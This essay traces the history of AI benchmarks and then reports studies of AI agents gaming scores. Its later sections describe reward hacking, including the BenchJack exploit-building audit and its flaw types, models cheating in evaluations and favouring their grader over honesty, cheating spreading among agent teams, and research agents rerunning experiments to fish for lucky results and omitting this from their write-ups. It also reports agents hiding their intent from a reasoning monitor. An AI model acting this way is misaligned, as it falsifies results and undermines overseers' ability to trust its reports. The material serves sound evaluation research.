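Other insiders also complained. In 1976 Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna examined AM, a program that Douglas Lenat had presented as rediscovering mathematical ideas such as prime numbers, and argued that Lenat's account did not match what the program did. Lenat and John Seely Brown replied that AM owed much of its success to a programming language that happened to suit mathematics. Readers could not easily settle the dispute, because the field had no common test for comparing AM with other programs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pleaded for more rigorous evaluation in a presidential address in 1984.

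These critics wanted more testing, but in 1973 Allen Newell, another founder of AI, had told experimental psychologists that their many clever experiments on narrow questions were not adding up to a theory of the mind. He recommended building complete models that could perform a whole task, or many tasks. The same complaint could be made about a field that sets a new record on a new benchmark every week.

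### Benchmarks that rescued unpopular ideas

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed to fund speech recognition by competition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before, the most accurate team would win the grant, and every team must share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on explicit rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics from recorded speech to work out the most probable words.

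The statistical model won narrowly, then decisively the next year, when DARPA invited five more teams. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but linguists who preferred theory had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The results settled a dispute that years of argument had not, even though the score was a crude count of correct words that took no account of whether a mistake changed the meaning.

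Quanta Magazine says that the more sophisticated system's poor performance helped cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. Koch and Peterson put the start of the slump earlier and blame the failure of expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to tasks such as medical diagnosis. They say DARPA turned to benchmarks because funders had already lost confidence in the older way of working.

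Something similar happened with neural networks. By the early 2000s most researchers preferred other methods, partly because neural networks were slow and difficult to train. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the error rate of a neural network called AlexNet was over ten percentage points lower than that of any entry using another method. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thinks that without benchmarks like ImageNet its acceptance might have taken many more years, or might still not have happened. The sceptics had good reason to change their minds, since ImageNet rankings have held up on quite different pictures.

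Benchmarks have also worked outside AI. Biologists have run a contest to predict protein shapes since 1994. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared a 2024 Nobel Prize after their models did far better in the contest than any earlier method, and Freiesleben and Zezulka call this the first Nobel Prize for benchmark-driven research.

In both the speech contest and ImageNet, the winning idea was unfashionable. Peer reviewers who disliked neural networks could find many reasons to reject a paper about them, but a ten-point lead was difficult to dispute. Benchmarks can help any idea that already works, even if it comes from people without reputation or connections, but they do much less for an idea that doesn't work yet.

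### Progress and monoculture

Koch and Peterson think benchmarks produced rapid progress but narrowed the field. They searched about 90,000 papers from leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for five approaches. Research on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while research on the other approaches, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, stayed at about the same level as the field grew. They call the result a monoculture. If researchers' careers depend on record scores, their safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current record-holder. Smaldino and McElreath's model of careless laboratories works in much the same way, with publications in place of scores.

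The timing suggests that benchmarks were not the only cause. DARPA's contests began in 1987, and for the next 25 years several families of methods competed on benchmarks, with different ones popular at different times. Around 2012, graphics chips and huge labelled datasets became available, and neural networks could exploit them better than rival methods. Google and Facebook then invested heavily. Koch and Peterson include all of this in their explanation. They also mention that journals in the earlier period expected more than accuracy. Papers often had a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that needed little data got credit for it. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced such graphs.

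The monoculture has had drawbacks. Deep learning needs more data and electricity than the methods it replaced, and its results are harder to explain. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted a prize at a major conference in 2017, they compared the field to alchemy because nobody understood why its methods worked. LeCun answered that abandoning the better-performing methods for lack of a theory would be like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. Judged by what the systems can do, LeCun's position has held up much better. It is less clear that the field had to choose between performance and other goals, since researchers could have kept reporting efficiency alongside accuracy.

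Koch and Peterson also conclude that AI advanced fastest after outsiders set its goals and reduced success to a number, which challenges the common belief that scientific progress requires free exploration. This should trouble anyone who wants to apply the maze to science, although the comparison is imperfect because computers also became vastly more powerful.

Recent papers have added more argument than data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats Koch and Peterson's finding that other methods faded, and agrees that benchmarks suit deep learning because larger models reliably score higher. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas, tested by experiments designed for each one, over small gains on a leaderboard. *From inference to prediction* (2026) presents new data showing that since 2015 the use of deep learning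 has grown faster than total scientific output in every broad area of science, while the use of logistic and linear regression has stagnated or grown more slowly than output. Regression is good at showing how one factor relates to another, so scientists may be giving up some explanation for better prediction. But the study counts how often each method is used, and scientists might have switched for reasons unrelated to benchmarks.

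### How could anyone show that a better idea was lost?

The most convincing evidence that benchmarks steer research away from better ideas is an old idea that returns and wins. AlexNet had almost the same design as LeNet, a network LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers where LeNet had about 10,000. A good idea therefore took more than twenty years to succeed, but it is less clear that benchmarks caused the delay. A test in 2000 that ranked neural networks below their rivals would have been right about what each could do on the computers of the time. The mistake was to judge the idea itself by that result, and another benchmark corrected it. Good ideas that are never revived leave no such record, so nobody can count them.

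Learning curves would help catch such cases earlier. In the example at the start of this section, a table of scores shows only that B is ten points behind, while a graph of scores against computing power shows it catching up. Researchers could draw such a graph for a neglected method at small scale to see whether it deserves a larger trial. Some methods would still be missed, because a curve's slope may change only at scales that nobody can yet afford to test.

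A funder could also try to answer Dehghani and colleagues' question by listing twenty neglected methods, choosing ten at random, and giving each of those a capable team and several years without requiring record scores. If some of the ten matched deep learning on an important task while the other ten made no progress, that would be strong evidence that the field had been dropping good ideas too early. Failure would be harder to interpret because, as Hooker argues, today's chips and software suit neural networks, so a rival method would not have the same chance even with the same budget.

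Comparing parts of the field is easier but less reliable. Between 2015 and 2020, the trend towards using fewer datasets was weaker in language research than elsewhere, and the Transformer, the most influential new design of the period, came from work on language. That fits the idea that concentration on a few datasets discourages invention. But a weaker trend does not show that language research was less concentrated to begin with. The Transformer is also a single case, and it won acceptance in the usual way, by beating the best existing scores in machine translation.

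## What happens when AI systems pursue the score themselves?

Karl Sims's creatures toppled forward because creatures that toppled left more offspring, and they had no information about the fitness function. A language model agent can read its instructions, search the files around it and reason about what the scoring program will check, so it can look for an easier way to get a high score during a test. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

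AI systems are also taking over work that researchers used to do. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says its staff use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development of new models, including to run experiments. An agent that picks the settings, runs the comparison and writes the paper has the same opportunities to inflate a result as a human researcher.

### Perfect scores without solving a task

Reward hacking means raising a score without accomplishing the intended task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an auditing tool built to find out how many benchmarks allow it. In three stages, BenchJack guides a coding agent to work out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, check the code for known types of flaw, and then write and test a program designed to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The program must start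 the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model under test.

Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten popular benchmarks for agents, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and reported 219 flaws. BenchJack's programs got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten.

The flaws fall into eight types. In three, the agent has too much access: it shares a workspace with the scoring program, can reach the reference answers, or has more permissions than it needs. In another three, the scoring program relies on material the agent controls. It may run code that the agent supplies, accept reports that the agent can alter, or pass the agent's text to an AI judge without safeguards. In the last two, the scoring program checks only for certain words or covers only part of the task. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark.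 A flaw in one task barely changes the overall score, so the total of 219 matters less than whether a benchmark has even one flaw that affects every task.

A second coding agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. Its repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones, much as Ofria's digital organisms got round his first fix. The first round of repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds, that share was below 10% on all four. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and the use of desktop software, though a stronger agent might still find exploits that BenchJack missed. On SWE-bench Verified and several others, the first repairs left most tasks exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame designs that don't separate the agent from the scoring program, and say the benchmarks'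 makers would have to rebuild them.

### How often ordinary models cheat

BenchJack is told to cheat, whereas an ordinary model is told to do the task. Suppose every task in a benchmark is exploitable and a model can honestly solve 60% of them. It scores 60% if it never cheats, 64% if it cheats successfully on a tenth of the tasks it can't solve, and 100% if it cheats successfully on all of them. Measuring the actual error in a score therefore requires examining the model's behaviour, because an audit shows only how large the error could be.

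Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs. They also describe IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had produced about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes written by humans. If it had failed all of those tasks without copying, it would have scored about 61%.

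In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. None of these choices is neutral, because a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

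Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI led its announcement of the model with a record on Terminal-Bench 2.1. BenchJack got a near-perfect score on a version of Terminal-Bench without solving any of the tasks. Anyone relying on OpenAI's record therefore has reason to ask how the company checked for cheating, though BenchJack's result does not show that cheating produced the record.

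METR adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured in one set-up may not apply in another.

### Models that favour their grader

A model that never cheats may still base its behaviour on what it predicts will earn a high score. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. If the grader rewards honesty and the developers also want honesty, a model that follows the developers' intentions and one that follows the grader will behave identically, so researchers cannot use an honesty benchmark to tell them apart.

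Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model sides with the grader or the user by changing what it believes each prefers. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer an explicit loop. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If, for example, the first copy uses the compact form in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points shows that the model tends to side with the grader.

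An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference, and it failed because models used that preference to infer what everyone else wanted. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required the compact form and concluded that the leadership must support EU law. Stating the preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either, because models may recognise a test. One model chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

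To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then tested copies of o3 saved at different points in a capability training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

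In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late copy had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents that favoured completing the task changed little. But once the same model believed that honesty would score well, it broke its promise only 9% of the time. A good result from such a model on an honesty test would mostly reflect what it thought the tester rewarded.

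These copies differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, and safety training may have changed the tendency. The rise was also larger on some evaluations than on others. But in a separate experiment, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b also shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference, by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

### Cheating that spreads

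Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether they also learn to cheat from one another. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

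When agents worked alone, 7% cheated to pass the faulty test. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the system had accepted each entry. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. In one experiment, Vaid told single agents, who had no cheat to copy, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Another explanation is that agents learn a working method from the record. This probably matters too, because most agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that the system had rejected it. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record cheated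 too.

Agents were much more likely to cheat despite a warning once the record showed that the system had accepted the earlier cheat. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 82% of agents cheated if the record showed this, compared with 20% if it did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat.

Cheating can spread widely from one agent, but it does not always do so. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents gave no warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating.

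The cheating rate also depends on the model. About four-fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The 94% rate also applies only to tasks that nobody can pass honestly, but OpenAI found many tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro that reject correct work. A developer who tests only one agent at a time could badly underestimate how much a team will cheat.

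### Agents that run the experiments

An agent that does research can produce a misleading paper, whereas cheating on a programming test affects only one score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's brought no real improvement.

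Both agents reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. The agents' logs show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In their write-ups, Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out. Both also made their methods sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

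Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found different faults. They took the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers and gave it to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use plus computing for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers and scored one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

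The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and never started over. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also gave too much weight to their most lenient AI reviewer and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

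Kirgis and colleagues nevertheless found no significant reward hacking. The agents abandoned marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them and reported negative results. Assistant agents misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught every case. Seven of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick their results.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. The paper discloses that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These biases could have lowered the scores, but they make the finding about honesty more convincing, because sceptics had little reason to overlook cheating.

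GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. When Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of their two questions as a check, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In Epoch AI's experiment, it reran training to get lucky scores and did not mention the reruns. Epoch AI gave it a number to beat, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy reviewers. The studies differed in many other ways, so they cannot show that the numerical target caused the difference in behaviour, but it would be worth testing the same agent on the same question with and without one.

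### Choosing results after the fact

The software around a model can also favour lucky results, whatever the model would do on its own. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out a research project and write the paper. Both run several versions of an experiment and use a language model to choose which one to take further or report.

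A sound AI research system would choose between experiments by their results on training data and on validation data, which is set aside for making such choices, and not by their test results. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate experiments whose training, validation and test results all agreed on which was best. They then reversed only the test results. A system that ignored the test set would have made the same choices. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the candidate with the worst training and validation results, but after the reversal it chose that candidate 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

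Some papers also omitted that the system had changed the data. Luo and colleagues had made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong at random, so a valid method should not score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in several runs because it had replaced the data with an easier set of its own or used only part of it. The two systems did not train on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately picked flattering metrics. Newer models might make better choices, but any system that shows test results to the model making those choices risks the same bias.

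### Does automation make research harder to trust?

Automation makes it easier to select lucky results. A human researcher who wants 20 more runs has to set them up and wait, while an agent can do them overnight and write a paper about the best one. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, careful laboratories lose because careful work takes longer, and agents increase that disadvantage if they speed up experiments more than checking. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a company could also select among whole papers, by submitting many AI-written ones for peer review and announcing only those accepted. METR likewise notes that reports of AI's contributions to AI research favour successes.

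However, agents can leave a much fuller record than people do. Epoch AI could see from the logs that its agents had rerun their training and why, whereas nobody can look up how many random seeds a researcher tried in 2017. Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help by asking a language model to detect four kinds of fault in AI-written research. It was right 51% of the time with only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

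The auditor detected 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. At those rates, if 100 papers in 1,000 had a fault, it would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 270. Better models should improve on this 2025 result, and even a poor auditor can help people choose which papers to read closely.

Logs are most useful when they record actions, such as the number of training runs, because a model's written reasoning may leave out its motives. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model had written nothing about it. Rewarding models for clean-looking reasoning can make these omissions worse. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained agents against a monitor that read their reasoning, which made the monitor's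 verdict another score for the agents to raise. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing that they intended to.

Automated research will probably be less reliable than human research where readers see only the paper, but could be more reliable where they also get the logs and code. Companies may be reluctant to publish logs of their most valuable work, but an outsider can test a method without the logs by keeping a test set that the agent never sees, running the finished method on it several times with new random seeds, and reporting the average. Rerunning the old experiment would not have helped the agents in Epoch AI's study on this test, and the outsider would not need to know whether the agents had meant to deceive anyone.
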